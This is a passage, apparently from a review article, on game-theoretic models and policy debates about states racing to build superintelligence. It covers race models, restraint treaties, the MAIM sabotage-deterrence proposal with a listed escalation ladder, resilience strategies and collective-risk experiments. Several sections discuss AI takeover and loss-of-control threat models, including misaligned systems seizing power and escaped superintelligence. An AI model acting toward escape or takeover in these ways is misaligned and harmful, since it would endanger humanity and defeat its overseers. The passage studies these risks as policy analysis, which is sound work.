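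These remedies are for honest mistakes. Shared evidence won't change the mind of a government that expects to gain from cheating, and such a government can promise to respect a vote and then ignore the result. Stopping it requires inspections or different incentives. It may be hard to tell a mistake from cheating, because a government that wants the prize is also likely to misread the evidence about safety. Governments' errors are also not independent, since they read much of the same research. This makes a lone optimist less likely, but it makes it more likely that all governments are wrong at once.

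### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom also considers what the world would need to do if a technology let any one of many actors ruin it. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. According to the hypothesis, continued technological progress will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

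The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present world order. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from secretly breaking the law. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People and governments also have very diverse motives, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

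| Type | What leads to devastation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can cause it | A nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery |
| **2a** | Powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to do something devastating | Nuclear weapons that give a great advantage to whoever strikes first |
| **2b** | A great many actors have incentives to do a little damage each | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
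| **0** | A technology has a hidden danger that even well-coordinated actors overlook | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |

A race to superintelligence most resembles type 2a. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and that they needed ten more years to settle the question. They would have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait. Superintelligence could also become a type 1 problem if small groups could afford to build it. An agreement between states would then be enough only if each state could also police its own territory. If all governments agreed that a system was safe and were wrong, the problem would be type 0, and a survival consensus would not help.

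Bostrom thinks that giving up technological progress is unrealistic, but that it makes sense to slow down especially dangerous research. Changing people's motives does little against type 1 vulnerabilities, where one malicious person may be enough to cause a catastrophe. It is more promising against type 2a, where persuading a few powerful states could greatly reduce the danger.

The more general remedies are extremely effective policing within states and strong governance over them. Bostrom describes an extreme form of policing, a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. If this cost $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would take less than 1% of global output. Global governance would mean the power to make every state comply, with inspections as intrusive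 as necessary. In theory, one dominant superpower could also enforce compliance.

Only global governance directly addresses a danger that comes from states. Domestic surveillance might make treaties easier to verify, but it could just as easily worsen conflict between states. Both remedies could also do great harm. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and if a harmful ideology took over a world government, the result might be permanent.

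Bostrom doesn't say whether the remedies are worth their drawbacks, and he considers the hypothesis itself an open question. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. Waiting for a clear danger before adopting the remedies might leave too little time, since Bostrom points out that international agreements can take decades and that the warning might be short.

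### More teams, fewer precautions

The formula for at least one defection counts the opportunities for something to go wrong. More competitors can also make each of them less careful, as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, showed in the report that became their 2016 article. Their model has n teams racing to build the first powerful AI, and works as follows:

- Each team has a capability c, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and μ.
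- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. A high μ therefore means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The enmity e runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

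Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team gains εse/μ. It also loses ε/n, because the additional risk matters only if it wins. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

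s = μ/(en),

so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. More teams make things worse because each team is less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters, while cutting corners helps it just as much as before.

If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take more risks than the strong ones. If they know everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a close race is dangerous. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

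| Number of teams | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **5** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **10** | 80% | 82% | 82% |

Halving the enmity reduces the three risks for five teams to 20%, 44% and 45%. In the model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing. Knowing about rivals usually increases the risk when enmity is high, but can reduce it when enmity is lower. With ten teams and e = 0.5, for example, the risk falls from 67% to 65%.

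More teams can also reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and if skill matters much more than cutting corners on safety. With μ = 10 and e = 1, the risk is 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Every team in this model has to build AI, so the model describes careless competition, not the breaking of a ban. It also leaves out the danger of repeated attempts, since only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.

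*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies whose research is dangerous throughout a period of rapid progress. Each company considers only its own share of the danger it creates, and that share shrinks as the number of companies grows. In an illustrative scenario, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4%. If only one company adopts the limit, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so most of the benefit depends on the limit applying to every company. In another version, each new company adds its own fixed hazard. Companies may then slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises.

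Tan's bleak result, that the harm from a shared catastrophe does not affect the decision to deploy, also holds for more than two players.

### What rivals know about each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states, using the same kind of formula as Roussel and colleagues. The decisiveness of the race, m, is the inverse of the uncertainty σ in Roussel and colleagues' model, so when m is higher, a small lead does more to raise a state's chance of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety is more likely to win the race.

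When states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and sacrifice safety to win. Close competition does more harm when a race is very decisive, so secrecy is safer in those races and openness is safer in less decisive ones. In the main numerical example, the switch comes when m, the measure of decisiveness, is 6, at which point a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low early in research and high near the end, so the same disclosure could reduce the danger early in a race but increase it later.

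Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with historical cases. In 1957 the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production, and the United States, which could not see the real numbers, rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviets had 4. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, publicly revealed a small gap and started the space race, while South Africa's secret nuclear programme started no race. These cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them to illustrate it, and a missile build-up is not the kind of accident it describes.

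In an extension of the model, the losing state's tests can also cause the disaster. Both states then take less care, because each benefits less from its own precautions. This version is probably closer to the situation with AI, where a developer that comes second can still lose control of its system.

### How unsafe development spreads

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates races among 100 players who tend to copy those who do well instead of calculating the best move. Safe players take precautions, which lower their payoff, and advance at speed 1. Unsafe players skip the precautions and advance at a higher speed s, but lose everything with probability r. Conditional players start out safe and then copy their opponent's last move.

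If the final prize is large and close, it outweighs everything else. Two safe players or two unsafe players get half the prize each on average, while an unsafe player gets all of it against a safe one. An unsafe player also reaches the prize s times as fast as a safe one, but keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − r.

Everyone is better off if all are safe when r is above 1 − 1/s. But safe behaviour spreads only if it does better against an even mix of safe and unsafe players, which requires

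1/2 > (1 − r)s(1 + 1/2), or r > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. For any risk in between, unsafe development takes over although everyone would be better off without it. In races between N teams, safe behaviour spreads only if

r > 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

The threshold is then 94% for five teams and 98% for ten. One unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to include one.

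Conditional players do not change the thresholds in a short race. In a long race, where regular income matters more than the final prize, safe and conditional players do much better. Han and colleagues find that some extra risk-taking in such a race can even benefit everyone if the danger is small.

A disaster in the main model harms only the player that causes it. Making it harm rivals as well barely changes the results for short races, because a safe player that has lost to an unsafe one has little left to lose. But human extinction would leave nobody to learn from it, so imitation is more relevant to how developers behave in the years before superintelligence, such as how long they test their systems, than to a final decision to build it.

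### How many states could build frontier AI

Nobody has a good estimate of n for the most advanced AI. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. These programmes aimed to build AGI, but most may have had no prospect of reaching the frontier.

Scher and colleagues' estimates of how soon other states would catch up suggest that only the United States and China matter at first, and that others could follow within a couple of years. An agreement might therefore have to restrain more states the longer it lasts. Suppose each capable state has an independent 5% chance of defecting each year. If only two states are capable, the chance of a defection within five years is 40%. If eight more become capable after the second year, that chance rises to 83%. Control of the chip supply could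 limit the number of capable states, while cheaper ways to train AI would raise it.

However, many states that could build a dangerous technology never try. In 2019 Bostrom counted only nine states with nuclear weapons, and Emery-Xu and colleagues name Argentina and Brazil among the states that could build them but have held back. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of risky technology races, a trailing state that is not very capable uses the technology only if it catches up with the leader. The few states competing for the lead may therefore account for most of the risk. If two leading rivals each have a 5% chance of defecting and eight other states each have a 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one defection is 13%, compared with 40% if all ten each had a 5% chance.

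## Arguments over whether a safe transition needs an agreement

Game models take the size of the prize and the chance of disaster as given. Strategists disagree about both, and their estimates largely determine whether they think states need a restraint agreement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks states need one. Others want a responsible state to win the race, rivals to restrain each other with threats of sabotage, or states to prepare for whatever happens.

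### Why one superintelligence could be enough

MIRI's *Summary* of its 2025 draft treaty begins by predicting that a superhuman AI made with present methods would probably cause a catastrophe, whoever built it. If so, a democracy that builds superintelligence to defend itself endangers everyone as much as a dictatorship that builds it to conquer, and a state does not become safer by staying out of the race. No government wants an AI that escapes control, but more capable AI brings benefits, and no government wants to fall behind a rival.

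Safety depends on the least careful state, so an agreement among only the willing states is not enough. MIRI thinks states that understand the threat may attack anyone who tries to build superintelligence. It presents an agreement as a way to avoid such wars, because states could check on each other and try sanctions before force.

The argument depends heavily on how likely the catastrophe is. If a superintelligence had only a 1% chance of escaping control, a lone defector would be risking everyone's lives, but everyone would probably survive, and the main worry would be what the winner did next.

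Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that loss of control is likely. They describe five ways in which AGI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- A misaligned system, meaning one that does not act as its makers intend, takes over.
- A person or group uses an obedient system to dominate the world.
- A state starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
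- A series of disruptions weakens societies until they collapse.
- People hand over decisions to AI bit by bit until they no longer control their own institutions.

If each of these five dangers had an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 23%. Better engineering could remove the first, but the other four also need political remedies, most of which require several states to act together. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore call international cooperation essential. Much of what they propose is milder than a ban, such as joint safety research and common testing rules. They also say states should refrain from building AGI if the risks at the time are too high.

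A common objection to MIRI's proposal is that governments lack the political will for it. MIRI replies that political will for a policy is often absent until it suddenly appears, and that a near miss, a surge of public support or a better understanding among policymakers could change matters quickly. This is a fair answer to the claim that an agreement is impossible, but it doesn't show that the change would come in time. If MIRI is right about the danger, the accident that convinced everyone might also cause human extinction.

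A government that rejects MIRI's prediction is a harder problem, because it sees advanced AI only as an advantage that its rivals have agreed not to pursue. The other states would have to stop it, which works only if the strongest of them accept the prediction.

### Winning first and using the lead for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known early case for the opposite course in 2024. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and he thought China could still win the race to build it. He concluded that the survival of the free world was at stake and that democracies should therefore build it first. Supporters of this view often add that a comfortable lead would make the transition safer, because a state that is well ahead could slow down at the dangerous moment without being overtaken.

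Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of the leading AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, also argued in 2024 that democracies must stay ahead. Later that year, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan in July 2025. The expectation behind these statements was still current in 2026, when *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) warned of an all-out race driven by the belief that the first state to reach AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

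Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind the case for racing. The first two are that AGI is feasible soon and that whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to dominate the world. The other two are that a state's security depends on who gets that advantage and that some rival is already racing or probably will. Supporters of racing also argue that safety research needs the most advanced systems, both to study and to do some of the work, so slowing AI would slow safety research too.

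People who hold this position assume that a rival will defect from any agreement and build superintelligence, so they think their own restraint would only let the rival win. But the rest of the world would see a state that followed their advice as the defector.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman give an example of how this reasoning could persuade even a state that puts survival first. Suppose the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build it instead, leading to either loss of control or Chinese domination, which the United States considers equally bad. It therefore decides to build, because that carries a 10% risk of such an outcome, compared with 20% if it stops.

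The calculation would give the opposite result if an agreement could bring the 20% below 10%. It also leaves out some of the dangers of building. Katzke and Futerman accept Aschenbrenner's premise that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and they also accept that states are rational and well informed. They argue that a state that races under those conditions must get past three barriers to win.

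The first barrier is war. A superintelligence that gave a decisive advantage would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, so China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence. They might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps using cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited. Amodei's call for "robust military superiority" gives them reason to worry. Better security would protect the American lead but make an attack more tempting, because rivals who could steal the technology might keep up and feel less need to attack.

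Katzke and Futerman see only three ways around this. The rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might keep its project secret, but the enormous data centres and the electricity they need would be hard to hide. Or China might not attack because it thought it could win the race, but then the race would have to be close, and the safety buffer would disappear.

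The second barrier is loss of control. An AI that could defeat the armed forces of the great powers could also defeat those of the state that made it. It would probably have to improve very suddenly to give a decisive advantage, since rivals could keep pace with gradual progress or interfere in time. Control is also hardest when improvement is sudden, because methods that worked on one system may fail on a much stronger one and nobody has time to find new methods.

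The third risk is concentrated power. Whoever controlled the superintelligence would gain the same advantage at home as abroad. A company, a project leader or part of the security services could overpower the American government, and democracy would depend on their goodwill. A race increases this risk because developers must work quickly and in secret.

If a state had an 80% chance of getting past each of the three barriers, its chance of getting past all of them would be about one half. The figures are invented, but they show how a state could be confident of getting past each barrier and still be foolish to start.

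Katzke and Futerman conclude that the reasons for racing are also reasons against it, since the more power superintelligence would give the winner, the more desperate rivals would become and the more dangerous an escaped system would be. This argument is strong against someone who expects superintelligence to bring total dominance but weaker against someone who expects only a moderate advantage, though that person also has less reason to race. It also does not address what a state should do when its rival is racing anyway.

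Katzke and Futerman also think that checks on an agreement could be far from perfect and that it might need little enforcement, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. In their illustration, each state's payoff is 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0, a state should hold back when it is more than 11% sure that its rival will too. That threshold rises to 58% if the state that held back alone gets −10 instead of 0. A government that fears domination about as much as extinction, as in their American example, would therefore need quite good checks.

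### Would the winner really dominate?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether winning the AI race would let a state dominate its rivals. If AI advances through a long series of levels, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. The winner may therefore need a large lead to dominate.

Such a lead would be hard to build and keep. A follower can copy much of the leader's work, for instance by training its own model on the leader's outputs. Spies can steal the model itself. In 2025, experts generally placed AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. A rival that could neither copy nor steal the technology might still sabotage it.

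Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that an intelligence explosion could turn a lead of weeks into an enormous one, but point out that a state gains nothing from a system it can't control, and that an explosion makes control harder. They also doubt that racing helps safety research. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities are useful only if someone is willing to stop when a system fails them, and a state that feels it must win will find it hard to stop.

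They summarise the argument with a set of payoffs, starting from a prisoner's dilemma in which each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a state that races alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 because of the added dangers, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because it is doubtful that the lone racer would achieve dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

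On these numbers, however, racing is never worse than holding back. It scores the same 3 against a restrained rival, and 1 instead of 0 against a racing one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to further benefits of cooperation, which could break the tie against a restrained rival. If they add even one point to mutual restraint, the game becomes a stag hunt. Extinction may also be much worse than domination by a rival, which would strengthen the case for restraint.

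They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They think no state is certain to race, and that a state that does makes its rival more likely to follow. Part of their evidence was that no real race to AGI was under way in July 2025, when governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between countries. That could change quickly, and if it did, their argument would be weaker.

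A narrow gap between rivals may be a reason to stop racing. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish might sensibly race an opponent who starts ten miles from it, but two runners side by side at the starting line should agree to cancel the race.

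Someone might object that AI has no finish line and that each step ahead could be worth more than the last. Goldstein and Salib reply that, in that case, two equal rivals gain least from their first steps, because each can match the other's investment. They propose a joint American and Chinese laboratory that would give both countries the best AI at the same time.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, the state far ahead is the one that can most safely pause. This is because racing in the model, unlike running in the footrace, adds a 15% risk of disaster. A large lead makes hurrying safer only if the main danger is losing to the rival.

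### Threats of sabotage in place of trust

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to restrain a rival without trusting it. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. Under MAIM, rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to dominate through superintelligence. If every state expects this, none should think the attempt worthwhile.

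The rivals would have a motive to attack whether or not the leading state could control its AI, because that state could disarm them if it kept control, and the system could threaten everyone if it didn't. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that the rivals would also have the means. Large data centres are hard to hide or bury, most laboratories have weak security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

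Sabotage would begin quietly, perhaps with an operation that spoils a training run, and could rise through open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, describes a longer ladder on which China might try to stop an American project:

1. Cyberattacks on data centres and training runs.
2. Deniable sabotage, such as hiring criminals to cut cables.
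3. Frequent assassinations of leading researchers.
4. Conventional missile strikes on data centres and power supplies.
5. Tactical nuclear strikes on the same kinds of target.
6. Nuclear explosions high above the United States, which would destroy electronics across the country.

Delaney thinks China would be much less likely to take the later steps than the earlier ones. The earlier steps also serve as warnings and leave time to negotiate.

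MAIM deals with a lone defector more directly than the other positions because it doesn't require the defector to sign an agreement or cooperate. It also gives states that can't build advanced AI a way to stop others from building it. Delaney suggests that Russia might have more reason than China to attack, since Russia has little hope of catching up. But MAIM fails against a defector that can hide its project or protect it well enough.

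Rivals therefore have to see how close a project is to superintelligence. They can watch chips, data centres, computing power and the movements of leading scientists. Hendrycks and Khoja are most concerned about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. They consider it the most plausible route to dominance and a plausible route to loss of control. From outside, a data centre where this is happening may look much like one that serves ordinary customers.

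In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that rivals would make serious mistakes, because new algorithms can matter as much as hardware and are much harder to see. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that needed comparatively little computing power. Progress may also be too sudden, or spread across too many laboratories, for spies to follow. Spying on a project also looks much like stealing from it.

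The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. It might also miss a real breakthrough. If each side also fears that the other is about to strike, both have a reason to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers, and that MAIM would reduce them through inspections, regular talks and agreed steps of escalation. They are right that a race would be dangerous without MAIM. But a policy of attacking on suspicion makes each false alarm more harmful, so it needs better information from the start.

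Critics also doubt that states could agree on what should trigger an attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where the trigger is unmistakable. A state could expand its data centres gradually, without ever giving its rival an obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

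Vague triggers are more dangerous if a recursion is fast. David Abecassis argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that one could finish in days or weeks, before anyone responded. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most forecasts give it months to years, and that states could choose an earlier trigger if it turned out to be faster.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that the threat gives a determined state little reason to stop if being attacked would leave it no worse off than obeying. A state that obeys gives up its AI programme anyway, whereas one that ignores the threat has a chance of succeeding before an attack destroys the programme. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such a state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that its rivals could keep escalating. They add that MAIM would be useful even if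 it only delayed the state.

The last reply changes the claim from deterring an opponent to delaying it. Delay may still be valuable, but it requires attacks that work, and Mazarr thinks they would not. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that a state that reached superintelligence first could prevent the attack.

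Delaney puts the chance that MAIM would happen in practice at about 25%, which he gets by multiplying three estimates. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. These estimates are one analyst's judgements, but they show how someone can think each step is likely and still doubt that all three will happen.

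MAIM also has problems that grow over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better chips and algorithms would eventually allow a state to advance without huge data centres, leaving fewer obvious targets. A long standoff might also encourage states to train AI systems to seek power over their rivals, an undesirable trait in a superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja intend MAIM to last only some years, until states can move to a more stable arrangement that they can verify. In that later form, MAIM looks much like a restraint agreement enforced by sabotage. MIRI wants states to agree first and reserve attacks for emergencies, while Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of attack to lead states to negotiate.

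### Preparing to ride it out

Frelinger and Mueller's "Rideout" strategy, published by RAND, draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter rivals' military uses of AI, without trying to win the race or slow it down. The aim is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever path development takes, and to leave leaders with as many options as possible.

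Mazarr, also at RAND, describes in more detail a similar strategy that he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would watch foreign AI closely and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, it would prepare society for attacks and accidents, with better computer security, stronger infrastructure and plans for operating when important systems fail.

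Mazarr thinks that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, which made striking first pointless, whereas MAIM depends on striking first. He would therefore hide, disperse and fortify AI infrastructure. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that heavy fortification could look like preparation for a bid for dominance, and the original MAIM proposal favoured putting data centres in remote places where an attack would kill fewer people. A government can't fully follow both strategies, because Mazarr wants to remove the vulnerability that MAIM relies on for stability.

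Resilience might even help a country that loses the race. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some accidents are inevitable in systems that have complex interactions between their parts and little slack to correct errors. Jackson expects AI to make such accidents more common, and notes that only one in five companies in a 2026 survey of AI users had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

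Jackson judges a country's benefit from advanced AI by what remains after losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. Suppose the first country to adopt it gains 10 units of benefit a year but loses 4 to such harms. A second country starts two years later and gains the same amount but loses only 1. After t years, the first has a net gain of 6t and the second 9(t − 2), so the second catches up six years after the first started and then pulls ahead.

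Under this strategy, a lone defector is one more hazard to prepare for. The preparations need nobody else's consent and would also help against terrorists and ordinary failures. This is an advantage over an agreement that any great power can refuse.

But resilience measures such as spare power stations would not help much against a rogue superintelligence that could kill everyone. Jackson deliberately focuses on outcomes between abundance and extinction, so his argument doesn't show that resilience would work against a threat of extinction. Mazarr responds that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, and at different times in different fields, so no single moment will give anyone total dominance and societies will have time to adapt.

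That would weaken the case for preventive war, but slow change could still be dangerous. Two of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's five catastrophes, the accumulation of disruptions and the gradual surrender of decisions to AI, could happen without a sudden leap. A country might also adapt to each new system until one arrives that it cannot stop.

### The facts behind the disagreement

The four positions rest on different beliefs about how AI will behave and what states can do about it:

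| Position | First-mover advantage | Loss of control | Defence against a rogue system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reach an agreement** | Matters little if nobody can control the result | Probable with present methods | Probably infeasible |
| **Win first** | Decisive | Manageable for a careful leader | Less urgent if the leader keeps control |
| **Threaten sabotage** | Potentially decisive | A serious risk, especially in a recursion | Best done before the system exists |
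| **Ride it out** | Limited by slow and uneven progress | One danger among several | Worth preparing for |

The size of the first-mover advantage depends largely on whether the winner could disarm a nuclear power. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could. States can keep their missile control systems off every network, and an attempt to physically disable the weapons might still leave dozens of warheads for retaliation. Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that AI could make a disarming strike possible, which would mean destroying almost all of an enemy's silos, mobile launchers and submarines. Even that may not be enough, since a strike that destroyed 95% of 600 warheads would leave 30. Hendrycks himself calls undermining nuclear deterrence "a high bar" in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*.

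Governments may act on the fear of such an advantage even if it is impossible. A state that suspects its rival can find its submarines has reason to put its remaining weapons on higher alert. Doubts that the advantage is achievable would therefore ease the competition only if both sides shared them.

Beliefs about loss of control and defence are harder to test, and they are linked to beliefs about the prize. An AI that could overcome every other country's defences would also be very hard to stop if it escaped. Defences strong enough to contain an escaped system would probably also protect a country from a rival's superintelligence, and so reduce the reason to race. It is therefore hard to believe both that the winner will dominate the world and that everyone could survive an accident.

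If superintelligence would overpower any army, the case for racing for dominance depends on the winner keeping control of it. MIRI and Aschenbrenner can agree about its power and still give opposite advice because they disagree about whether its makers could control it.

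## Experiments and staged exercises on collective restraint

Theoretical models and strategic arguments describe what states should do if they pursue their interests carefully. Researchers have also tested what people do when their safety depends on each other's restraint, mostly in laboratory games for small sums of money. Others have asked people to play the American and Chinese governments in an imagined race to advanced AI, or have given similar choices to AI models. Nobody in these tests faced a real catastrophe, but the human players, unlike the states in a theoretical model, could misjudge each other, lose their nerve or keep a promise that cost them money.

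### Paying to avoid a shared disaster

In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the collective-risk game as a small-scale version of climate negotiations. Six students each received €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group paid in at least €120 altogether, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, they lost all of it with a probability they knew from the start. Players could see each other's payments but could not talk.

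| Risk of losing everything | Each keeps if all pay half | Each keeps on average if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| **90%** | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| **50%** | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| **10%** | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 90% risk, paying a fair share left players with five times as much money, on average, as gambling did, yet half of the groups still failed, most of them narrowly. At a 10% risk, players were right to refuse, because a fair share was more than they could expect to lose by gambling. In general, a group gains by paying if the share of its wealth that it must give up is smaller than the risk of losing everything. A restraint agreement that cost countries 5% of their wealth would therefore be worthwhile at a 10% risk of catastrophe. Milinski's students did not pay enough at that risk, but they had to give up half of their money.

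The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* describes a later experiment by a team led by Milinski. Players cooperated less if the reward for success came some weeks later, and less still if it went to future generations. A government that restrains its AI companies faces the drawbacks during its own term, while much of the benefit may come after it has left office.

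### A danger line that nobody can locate

Milinski's students knew exactly how much they had to pay, but nobody knows how much restraint would keep AI safe. This kind of uncertainty matters a great deal. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested it with 400 students, who played in groups of ten and did not know that the game was about the climate.

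Each player could contribute up to ten chips that cost €0.10 each and up to ten that cost €1 each. Each contributed chip earned every group member €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before choosing, players proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, but neither was binding.

Suppose everyone contributes 15 chips, which costs each player €6. A player who contributes nothing saves the €6 but triggers the €15 loss, and so ends up €9 worse off. If the others contribute nothing, however, contributing nothing is still the best reply. With a known danger line, the game is therefore a stag hunt, and the pledges helped players settle on the better outcome. Eight of ten groups avoided disaster when both the line and the loss were known, and all ten did when the line was known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20.

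Both groups that failed did so because one of their ten players contributed far less than promised. Only two of the 200 players in these games (1%) did this, but it was enough to make two of the 20 groups fail. A group that plans to contribute exactly what it needs has nothing to spare, so the game becomes a weakest-link problem even though it adds the players' contributions together.

Barrett and Dannenberg then made the line uncertain, so that it could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and cooperation collapsed. Disaster was certain in 16 of 20 groups and at least 80% likely in the other four, which also failed when a spinning wheel set the line at the end. On average, players proposed a group total of about 167 chips, but the groups contributed fewer than 80.

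This is because each chip now makes disaster only slightly less likely. If the line could be anywhere within a range of R chips, one more chip within that range reduces the risk by 1/R, which is worth €15/R to the player who buys it. An expensive chip costs that player €0.95 after subtracting the €0.05 it earns. Buying it is worthwhile only if 15/R is at least 0.95, which means R can be no more than about 15.8. With a range of 100 chips, a player would spend €0.95 to reduce the expected loss by €0.15.

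The theory therefore predicts a sharp break between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for it and found it:

| Where the line could be | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| **150 exactly** | 8 of 10 | 98% |
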